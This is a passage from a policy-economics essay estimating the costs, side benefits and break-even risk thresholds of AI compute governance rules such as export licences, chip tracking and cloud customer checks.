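Experts can also lose credibility by failing to warn. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought their tornado warnings were inaccurate, whether because of false alarms or missed tornadoes, trusted the National Weather Service less. People with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a warning. In LeClerc's experiment, the advice that waited for a 40 per cent chance of frost had the fewest false alarms but missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and people followed it less closely than the advice at 20 or 30 per cent.

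Volcano evacuations are a starker comparison. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated about 70,000 people for months, amid a bitter dispute between scientists, and no major eruption followed. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that later reviewers still judged the evacuation justified. When Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia erupted in 1985, the authorities failed to evacuate the town of Armero in time. Mudflows killed some 23,000 people in the area, and criticism of the failure to evacuate has lasted for decades.

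Suppose a false alarm costs an expert's reputation $F$ and silence before a real disaster costs it $M$. An expert who cared only about reputation should speak up when the chance of disaster is above

$$p^* = \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If staying silent about a real danger is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm, raising the alarm is justified once the chance of danger exceeds about 9 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is 5 per cent can still say so and ask for a registry rather than a pause.

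Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director when it held back GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic, came to a similar view. Looking back in 2024, he argued in his newsletter for supporting a few policies that would be good in any future rather than betting on one forecast. He also worried that calls for drastic measures had provoked a backlash against AI safety. The blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the danger from AI seriously, has argued that a hand-picked old panic that came to nothing is poor evidence about a new one. He is right about unrelated panics, but repeated failed forecasts by the same people are better evidence against them.

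A rough calculation suggests that the cost of lost credibility is modest. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the same advocates will correctly warn of some other danger in the next decade, and that acting on the warning would save $20 billion. If the false alarm about AI makes governments 5 percentage points less likely to act, the expected loss is

$$0.10 \times 0.05 \times \$20\text{ billion} = \$100\text{ million}$$

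If acting early could have cut the cost of a pandemic by $1 trillion, the loss would be $5 billion, though all of these numbers are invented. Advocates would be blamed less for rules that Congress adopted mainly because of China, unless they had spent years claiming credit for them.

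## What do the rules give back if no crisis comes?

A compute rule is no-regret only if its ordinary benefits, such as less fraud, fewer stolen chips or better-planned power stations, would cover its cost even if AI never causes a crisis. A benefit counts only if the rule causes it. If a cloud company would have checked a customer's credit card anyway, a law requiring the check prevents no extra fraud. A benefit is also a weak argument for a rule if a cheaper measure would achieve it.

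The share of each rule put down to AI safety doesn't matter here, because the same share applies to costs and benefits.

### Crime on rented servers

Criminals rent servers to send fraudulent emails, control hacked computers and store stolen files. Some also take computing without paying for it. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Nebraska man with cheating two cloud companies out of more than $3.5 million of computing, which he used to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. Checks on foreign customers, like those the Commerce Department proposed that year, would not have targeted him.

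The Bureau of Industry and Security put no dollar value on the benefits of that proposal. If a broad scheme cost $300 million a year, it would need to prevent about 86 frauds the size of the Nebraska one every year to break even. The real number would be higher, because unpaid computing costs the provider less than its list price.

Ordinary cybercrime is a bigger target. Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. If a fifth of those losses depended on rented American servers, which is a guess, customer checks would have to prevent about 9 per cent of that fifth to cover $300 million.

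### The advisory committee's finding

*Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) concluded that verifying foreign customers' identities, as the presidential order of January 2021 required, would be unlikely to reduce foreign attackers' abuse of American servers. The report came from the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the US president and which the White House had asked in December 2022 to study the problem. The committee approved the report unanimously, according to Nextgov's *White House panel recommends public-private task force to protect domestic infrastructure* (2023).

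Its main reason was that the attackers who worry investigators most, such as groups backed by foreign governments, are also the best at passing as Americans. They can use American internet addresses, phone numbers and street addresses. They can also break into an existing customer's account, which checks on new customers do nothing to prevent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a thriving criminal market in stolen log-ins for cloud accounts, many of them dormant. ITIF gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that used valid accounts and kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

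NSTAC also heard that identity checks would increase demand for stolen identities and might drive attackers to foreign hosts that don't cooperate with American investigators. Security agencies have been trying to push criminals the other way. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Bulletproof defense* recommends that internet providers filter out traffic from "bulletproof" hosts, which cater to criminals, partly to force those criminals onto legitimate hosts that respond to complaints. Identity checks at the legitimate hosts could drive some of them back. But if internet providers filtered this traffic thoroughly, a criminal who couldn't pass an identity check would have fewer places to go.

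The committee based its finding on informed opinion rather than measurement, and some of the people who wrote it had a stake in the answer. An Amazon Web Services employee helped lead the working group, which included staff from Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Cloudflare. The White House had also asked for proposals that kept the existing voluntary approach. Some officials told the committee that checks would make threats easier to monitor, though at least one admitted having no data on whether the checks would be useful. The committee wrote that nobody had documented well how common the abuse was.

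NSTAC also judged identity checks more harshly than the measures it preferred. It praised voluntary precautions for raising attackers' costs, while conceding that they might not eliminate abuse. Identity checks could raise costs too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* explains that attackers often abandon accounts before anyone can investigate. If each new account required a $20 false identity, an attacker who went through 1,000 accounts a month would spend $20,000 a month. That might stop a small-time fraudster, though not a foreign intelligence agency.

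The 2024 proposal would have produced some evidence by requiring each provider to report every year how many foreign customers it couldn't verify and how many accounts it refused to open. Without such a scheme, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition could fairly complain that, three years after the order, there was no reliable data on how much harm the checks would prevent. The lack of data doesn't prove that the checks are useless, but nobody has shown that their benefits justify their costs even if no crisis comes, which is what calling them no-regret implies.

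### What cloud companies do anyway

Cloud companies lose money when customers don't pay, so they already have a good reason to stop them. NSTAC found that many block automated sign-ups and compare a new customer's postal address with the telephone number and internet address. Some limit how much computing a newcomer can use until the company trusts them, or train software on past frauds to score new applicants. The Nebraska man got round such limits by persuading the companies to give him more computing and let him pay later, so a legal duty to check his passport would probably have added little.

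Hosts have less reason to spend money preventing attacks on other people. If a paying customer uses a server to steal from a hospital, the hospital bears most of the loss, though the host may care about its reputation. Small hosts may also lack the tools to prevent such attacks, which NSTAC blamed on cost and on disagreement about which protections work. A rule could achieve something here that the market doesn't.

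There are alternatives to an identity rule, though. NSTAC wanted the government and industry to agree on a set of good practices and help smaller companies adopt them. The Institute for Security and Technology proposed an industry consortium. ITIF would give companies that already take security seriously a firmer exemption than the 2024 proposal offered, and put extra duties only on the lax ones. Any of these would probably cost less than checking everyone's identity, and would deal more directly with stolen accounts.

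The remote-access rule would prevent even less crime than the broad scheme. Few ordinary criminals need 750 H100s, and a company renting out that much computing, at $13 million a year, will check whether its customer can pay even without the rule. The rule also costs much less, perhaps $45 million a year, mainly because it leaves out the people who commit most cybercrime. The broad scheme is expensive but has larger possible benefits.

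### Idle and stolen chips

Nvidia first offered its monitoring program to help customers run their data centres. At $2 an hour each, the roughly 100,000 chips enrolled so far could earn about $1.75 billion a year if they were always in use. If the program increased the time they were in use by one percentage point, their owners would gain about $17.5 million a year, or half to 70% of the $25 million to $35 million a year that a tracking system might cost.

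Little of this benefit would come from a tracking law. The program is free and helps the owners themselves, so most of those who would gain from it have reason to install it without being required to. The Chip Security Act would require companies to establish where their chips are, but a chip's location doesn't show whether it is overheating or idle.

Tracking could also help owners recover stolen chips. A server with eight H100s holds about $240,000 worth of chips and fits in a van. But a location signal works only if the thief connects the chip to a network. Judging by smartphones, disabling stolen goods works better than finding them. In 2013 Apple added a lock that makes an iPhone useless without its owner's password. Officials reported that iPhone robberies fell by more than a third in San Francisco and about a quarter in London over the next six months, though some thieves seem to have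 switched to other brands. A similar lock on AI chips would be the kill switch that foreign buyers already fear. Chipmakers could instead refuse repairs and software updates for chips that owners report stolen, without tracking chips worldwide.

Easier export licences could be worth far more than recovered chips. If officials knew where chips were, they might approve sales that they now refuse. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 per cent, $47 million of extra sales, or about 0.01 per cent of what it sells in a year, would cover even the higher cost estimate. There is no sign of this yet, as BIS extended licensing to four South-East Asian countries even though Nvidia was already requiring some partners in the region to enrol. While chips are scarce, an extra licence mostly changes who gets them. And because the benefit exists only when another compute rule restricts the sale, it could reduce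 the cost of the whole package of rules but couldn't make the package better than having no rules.

### Electricity and statistics

Reports on data centres could help electricity companies decide what to build. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres would use between 6.7 and 12 per cent of American electricity by 2028. If the share is only 6.7 per cent, a company that planned for 12 will have built power stations that nobody needs yet. Delaying one unnecessary $2 billion station by a year would save $140 million at a 7 per cent discount rate. If 1,000 data centres each spent 40 hours a year on reports at $118 an hour, the reports would cost $4.7 million a year. They would cover that cost if they prevented one such mistake every 30 years.

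The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their power use as well as their chip imports. The power figures could help electricity planners, since operators may have reserved far more electricity than they will need.

But electricity companies already meter what their customers use. They need to know which planned data centres will actually be built, and a count of installed chips wouldn't help much with that. A 2025 Texas law addresses this by requiring very large customers to disclose whether they have asked for the same power elsewhere in the state. The European Union has required data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy use since 2024. Neither government needed a fear of AI to do this, so the benefit can't be credited to compute governance. But compute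 governance could use the same forms, since adding a question about chips to a report that operators must already file would cost very little.

The answers would also improve trade statistics by showing where chips really are, which Nvidia's revenue figures for Singapore did not. The value of better statistics is hard to estimate, but it wouldn't have to be large to justify a single extra question.

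### Trade secrets

The EU requires developers to protect models from theft if training them took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This could benefit developers even if the models are harmless, because a thief could sell the models or use them to compete with their owner.

Suppose a developer spends an extra $2.4 million a year on security, and a theft would cost it half the model's training cost. For a model that cost $174 million to train, the spending pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by about 3 percentage points. For a $17 million model, it would have to cut the chance by about 28 points, which is hard to believe. The extra security is therefore most likely to be worthwhile for the companies with the most expensive models, which also have the strongest reason to buy it without a law.

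A security standard might still help a company that stores its secrets in someone else's data centre and can't check the security itself. But customers can already ask for an independent security audit, and many cloud companies pay for one to win business. Better protection against outsiders also doesn't stop theft by insiders. In 2024 prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI data centres. His job gave him access to the files.

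Even a standard that prevents model theft benefits the world less than it benefits the country that adopts it. The owner of a stolen model still has the model, so much of the owner's loss is the thief's gain. The rest of the harm comes mainly from companies investing less in work that others can steal.

### Benefits against costs

The remaining two instruments are compute thresholds and export licences. Thresholds lead to public reports that help customers compare models, but the largest developers already publish much of this information. Export licences may lengthen the American lead over China, but that is mainly a national benefit, and nobody has reliably estimated its value.

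| Instrument | Side benefit | Evidence | Does it plausibly cover the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on ordinary cloud customers | Less fraud and cybercrime | No measurements; NSTAC thought a reduction unlikely | Probably not |
| Checks on very large customers | Fewer unpaid bills | Weak; providers have reason to check anyway | No |
| Chip tracking | Better-run data centres, recovered chips, easier export licences | Owners can get the first without a law; little evidence for the others | Not yet, but slightly easier licensing would be enough |
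| Reports on data centres | Better electricity planning and trade statistics | Indirect, but the possible savings are large | Yes, if added to existing energy reports |
| Security duties | Less theft of models | Known thefts, but no measure of how many a standard would prevent | Only for the most expensive models, whose owners would mostly do it anyway |
| Reports triggered by compute thresholds | Better-informed customers | Weak | Probably not |
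| Export licences | A longer American lead | Disputed | Not globally; nationally it depends on the value of the lead |

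## How large is the whole premium, and what risk would justify it?

Few of the side benefits clearly cover their costs, so most of the premium remains. The earlier estimates add up to roughly $0.9 billion to $3.8 billion a year for all the rules, whatever their purpose, and about $120 million to $450 million for the part attributed to AI safety. Export licences account for most of each total.

### The ledger

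All figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Cost | Low | High | Who pays | Deadweight or transfer | Does repeal end it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | 36 | 72 | AI developers | Deadweight | Yes | Guessed staffing |
| Customer checks under the remote-access rule | 45 | 300 | Data centres and chip suppliers | Deadweight | Yes | Published rates, invented numbers of firms |
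| Chip tracking | 25 | 110 | Chipmakers, customers, taxpayers | Deadweight | Mostly | Published estimates for servers and officials, guesses for the rest |
| Export licences: chipmakers' lost profit | 800 | 2,900 | Mainly Nvidia's shareholders | Partly a transfer to rival chipmakers | Perhaps not | Company accounts, disputed assumptions |
| Export licences: cancelled data centres | 0 | 300 | Investors | Deadweight | Partly | Invented returns |
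| Weaker competition in the cloud | 0 | 150 | Cloud customers | Deadweight | Slowly | Invented prices |
| Lost privacy | Not priced | Not priced | Customers and their contacts | Deadweight | No, for leaked files | Good on leaks, poor on compute rules |
| Friction with partner states | Not priced | Not priced | The United States and its partners | Both | Unclear | A few weeks of reactions |
| Lost credibility | Not priced | Not priced | Safety advocates, and people who ignore later warnings | Deadweight | Slowly | Analogies |
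| **Total** | **906** | **3,832** | | | | |
| **Total without export licences** | **106** | **632** | | | | |

The high figure for customer checks comes from tripling the earlier guesses about the number of data centres, their customers and their suppliers. The high figure for tracking comes from multiplying its three least certain items by five. The range for chipmakers' lost profit is based on the assumptions that other buyers replace 80 to 100 per cent of the refused sales and that Beijing would have blocked half of those sales anyway.

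The next table compares these full costs with the safety premium, which includes the whole cost of compute thresholds and a tenth of all other costs.

| Rules included | Full cost ($ million a year) | Safety premium ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 906 to 3,832 | 123 to 448 |
| All except export licences | 106 to 632 | 43 to 128 |
| Compute thresholds only | 36 to 72 | 36 to 72 |
| All, if nobody else buys the refused chips and Beijing blocks none | About 24,000 | About 2,400 |

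Export licences make up more than 80 per cent of the full cost. Repealing them would save more than their own cost, because the remote-access rule and chip tracking exist mainly to stop people from getting round them. Without any export controls, little would be left except the thresholds.

The last row is a stress test, but it would become more realistic if Nvidia's spending ended the chip shortage. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that $203 billion of Nvidia's supply commitments fall due in its next financial year.

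The row for chipmakers' profit shows a national cost. A global estimate would subtract what Huawei and others gain and add what Chinese companies lose by using worse chips. Nobody has reliably measured either, so the global total could be higher or lower.

The ledger also leaves out one-off costs, mainly up to $5.3 billion of charges on unsold chips at Nvidia and AMD and perhaps $0.5 billion from delays in Malaysia. Spread over ten years at a 5 per cent discount rate, these would add about $750 million a year to the full cost, or $75 million to the safety premium. They matter to anyone judging whether the rules were a good idea, but much less to a government deciding whether to keep them, because repeal wouldn't recover the money already lost.

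The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill's mandate on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year. That figure covers only companies that don't need an export licence and would have to answer the government's questions. It omits what licensed exporters would spend on the tracking itself, because federal budget law doesn't count a condition for getting a licence as a mandate.

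### Costs that are easy to count twice

Suppose an investor plans a $1 billion data centre in Malaysia, including $600 million of Nvidia chips, and BIS refuses the licence. Adding Nvidia's $600 million of missed sales to Malaysia's $1 billion of missed investment would count the chips twice. Neither figure measures a loss, either, because the investor keeps the money and Nvidia doesn't have to make the chips.

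At a margin of 71.3 per cent, Nvidia loses about $430 million of gross profit if nobody else wants the chips, and little or nothing if someone does. If the investor's next-best project earns two percentage points less, the investor loses $20 million a year. Those losses fall on different people, so both count. If the investor's next-best project is the same data centre in Norway, Nvidia still makes its sale and the only loss is the investor's $20 million a year.

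Other overlaps are harder to spot. Jefferies' forecast for the remote-access rule partly repeats the lost direct sales. A fall in a chipmaker's share price reflects the profits that investors expect it to lose, so adding the two would count the same loss twice. When a cloud company raises its prices to pay for customer checks, it passes the cost on to its customers, and that cost should be counted only once. The Congressional Budget Office also expects the Chip Security Act to lead to more refused licences, and any sales lost that way should be counted under export licences rather than tracking.

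### How likely would the danger have to be?

Nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe, but we can work out how likely one would have to be for the rules to pay for themselves. If the rules cost $C$ a year, a catastrophe would cost $L$, and the rules would avert a share $f$ of that loss, they are worth having when the yearly probability $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{f L}$$

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of $10 trillion, somewhat less than the $13.8 trillion of output that the International Monetary Fund expected the world to lose to COVID-19 by 2024. If the rules would avert 10 per cent of that loss, they would save $1 trillion. At a cost of $10 billion a year, they would break even if the chance of a catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent over a decade. At $100 million a year, they would break even if the chance were 0.01 per cent a year.

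This is *break-even analysis*, which security agencies use when they can't estimate how likely an attack is. The *Break-even Analysis* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a defence glossary, gives the example of a policy that would have had to make attacks a hundred times less likely to cover its cost. Officials rejected the policy because they thought such a large reduction was implausible. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* applied the method to a proposed American rule on travel documents at land borders, because the data were too poor to estimate the rule's benefits directly.

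An article in Slate discussed how many terrorist attacks would have to take place to justify the increase in American spending on homeland security. John Mueller and Mark Stewart, who developed that test, calculated that the spending would have to stop more than four attacks a day if each would have done $100 million of damage. A policy can continue even if it fails such a test. The Cato Institute found that officials seemed too afraid of the public's reaction to relax security measures that weren't worth their cost.

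For compute governance, $f$ is the least certain number in the formula. The table assumes a fixed loss of $10 trillion and shows the yearly probability at which the rules break even.

| Yearly cost | Averts 50% | Averts 10% | Averts 1% | Averts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million (all but export licences, low) | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| $630 million (all but export licences, high) | 0.013% | 0.063% | 0.63% | 6.3% |
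| $3.8 billion (everything, high) | 0.08% | 0.38% | 3.8% | 38% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| $24 billion (stress test) | 0.48% | 2.4% | 24% | Never |

Even if the cost is known, the break-even risk is uncertain by a factor of 100 if the rules might avert anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent of the loss. Breaking $f$ into steps can help narrow that range. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger comes from a system the rules cover, a 20 per cent chance that a government then uses its powers in time, and a 50 per cent chance that this prevents the loss. Then $f$ is 5 per cent, and the $3.8 billion package breaks even at a risk of about 0.8 per cent a year. The middle step deserves the most doubt, and a chip registry averts nothing if no government is willing to slow development.

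If averting $1 trillion of losses takes a slowdown that itself costs $200 billion, the rules save only $800 billion. A $10 billion premium is then justified only if the yearly chance of those losses is at least 1.25 per cent, instead of 1 per cent.

The table uses full costs because the safety share applies equally to costs and benefits, so it doesn't change the break-even probability. Export rules that cost $3 billion and would avert 5 per cent of the loss break even at a probability of 0.6 per cent a year, whatever the share. A benefit unrelated to safety would lower that probability. If the American lead over China is worth $2 billion a year, safety benefits need to cover only the remaining $1 billion, and the break-even probability falls to 0.2 per cent.

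The same method can handle costs that have no price. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) quotes the White House budget office's advice to use a threshold analysis when important effects have no monetary value. With a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe and $f$ at 10 per cent, the rules save $5 billion a year on average. The full package costs at most $3.8 billion a year outside the stress test, so the unpriced costs to privacy and credibility and from friction would together have to exceed $1.2 billion a year for the package to cost more than it saves. Leaks from a few thousand customer files would cost far less than that, but a Chinese cut in mineral exports could easily cost more.

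### What societies pay for other precautions

The nearest comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* lists about €172 million in member-state contributions for this work in 2026, out of a regular budget of €442 million. The €172 million is within the range for the safety premium, so spending a few hundred million dollars a year on checking a dangerous technology would not be unusual.

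The comparison makes nuclear inspection look cheaper than it is, though, because the IAEA's budget leaves out what governments and power stations spend on keeping records and receiving inspectors. The compute equivalent of that budget is closer to the $2.4 million a year for BIS staff than to the total cost of compute governance. The IAEA's budget may also be too small, since the EU expects the agency's legal duties to require more money.

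The money doesn't guarantee access either. The IAEA (2026) reported in March that it hadn't been able to check Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium for more than eight months. Data centre inspectors would face the same problem if a government refused to let them in.

Banks spend far more on detecting money laundering. The Bank Policy Institute's 2018 study found that 19 American banks employed about 14,000 people on it and spent roughly $2.4 billion in a year, several times the ledger's highest estimate for everything except export licences. Much of the difference is due to scale, since banks must watch millions of ordinary customers. Covering every cloud account would bring a compute scheme's costs closer to the banks'. Money laundering also certainly exists, so the banks' spending buys something even in an ordinary year.

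Some experts think pandemics, a danger of comparable size, justify much more spending. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that an adequate preparedness system would need about $31 billion a year. Governments have been slow to fund it even after COVID-19, which suggests that they don't decide what to spend on precautions by comparing expected losses.

The year-2000 repairs cost more than any of these over a short period. The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on them between 1995 and 2001, or $14 billion a year. The economy absorbed this without obvious difficulty. But engineers could test for the year-2000 problem in advance, and nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe. The comparison shows that compute governance is affordable, but not that it is worth the money.

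### Jones's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what share of its income the United States should devote to preventing AI from killing everyone. He begins with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000).

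In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives after about ten years. If each person spends $x$, the risk is

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\, e^{-kx}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk if nobody spends anything, $\varphi$ is the share of it that spending can remove, and $k$ measures how effective the spending is. The main case assumes a 1 per cent risk, half of it removable. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Jones places no value on future generations.

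The best choice in this case is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. When Jones changes one assumption at a time, the best level of spending ranges from 5.9 per cent, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 per cent, if he also counts one future generation as large as the present one. He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between zero and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent.

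One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion, so the ledger's $3.8 billion is little more than a hundredth of what Jones thinks is usually worth spending.

But the figures in his March 2025 draft don't seem to support so much spending. Paying 15.8 per cent of $85,000 for ten years costs each person about $134,000. In return, the risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. He appears to compare the full benefit with one year of spending rather than ten. With all ten years counted, the first dollar spent in the main case would yield about 40 cents in lives saved, and the best amount to spend would be zero. No spending would be worthwhile unless the risk over the decade exceeded roughly 2.4 per cent.

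Many AI researchers think the risk is higher than that. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. His case for large spending could therefore still hold after the correction, but it would depend on accepting such estimates, and Jones claims in the draft that it does not. When the paper became a book chapter, he kept the conclusion that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified in most cases.

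His result is also weak evidence about compute governance in particular. Under his assumption about effectiveness, spending $3.8 billion would reduce the chance of extinction by less than one in two million. Compute rules might reduce it much more per dollar, because they apply to a few companies and a scarce product, but that is another guess about $f$.

Other economists have made even higher estimates. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that society should give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even if the risk is only about 1 per cent. But that figure is for removing the danger completely, which no compute rule could do.

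*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that Jones takes for granted that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without considering what it would gain from harming or helping them. If people would be useful to some of these systems, the chance of catastrophe is lower than the chance of building one. This criticism doesn't apply to the risk of people misusing AI, which Jones also includes.

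### Can a large enough loss justify anything?

All the lives in the United States are worth about $3,400 trillion if each is valued at $10 million. If that is the potential loss, a $10 billion premium that averts 10 per cent of it breaks even at a yearly chance of about one in 34,000. If the loss also includes the people who might live in the next million years, almost any precaution passes this test, however unlikely the danger. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that handing over the wallet seems a good bet, even if the chance of receiving the reward is tiny.

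One reply is that the calculation does not always justify spending. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is 0.1 per cent, even though the loss would be everyone's life. He gets this result because he values only people alive today and requires the money to reduce the risk. The reply would be weaker if he counted millions of future generations.

A better reply is that a compute rule might also make a catastrophe slightly more likely, for example by damaging relations with China. If the rule has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and the same chance of causing it, the two cancel out, however large the loss would be. An advocate therefore needs some evidence that the rule reduces the risk on balance, and the size of the loss is not evidence of that.

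The money also has other uses. If extinction is bad enough to justify the cost of compute governance, it also justifies spending on vaccine research, safer laboratories and work on making AI systems reliable. A government can't pay for everything that might prevent extinction, so it has to compare how much risk each option removes per dollar.

Supporters of compute governance can also answer that their argument doesn't need tiny probabilities or astronomical losses. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, about as much as one that has already happened, and the full $3.8 billion package would avert 10 per cent of that loss, the package is worth its cost when the yearly chance of the disaster is above 0.38 per cent. People can reasonably disagree about whether AI is that dangerous, but 0.38 per cent a year is far above the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging. The argument is much more exposed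 to the objection if the rules would avert only 0.1 per cent of the loss, because then the yearly chance would have to be above 38 per cent or the loss would have to be a hundred times larger.
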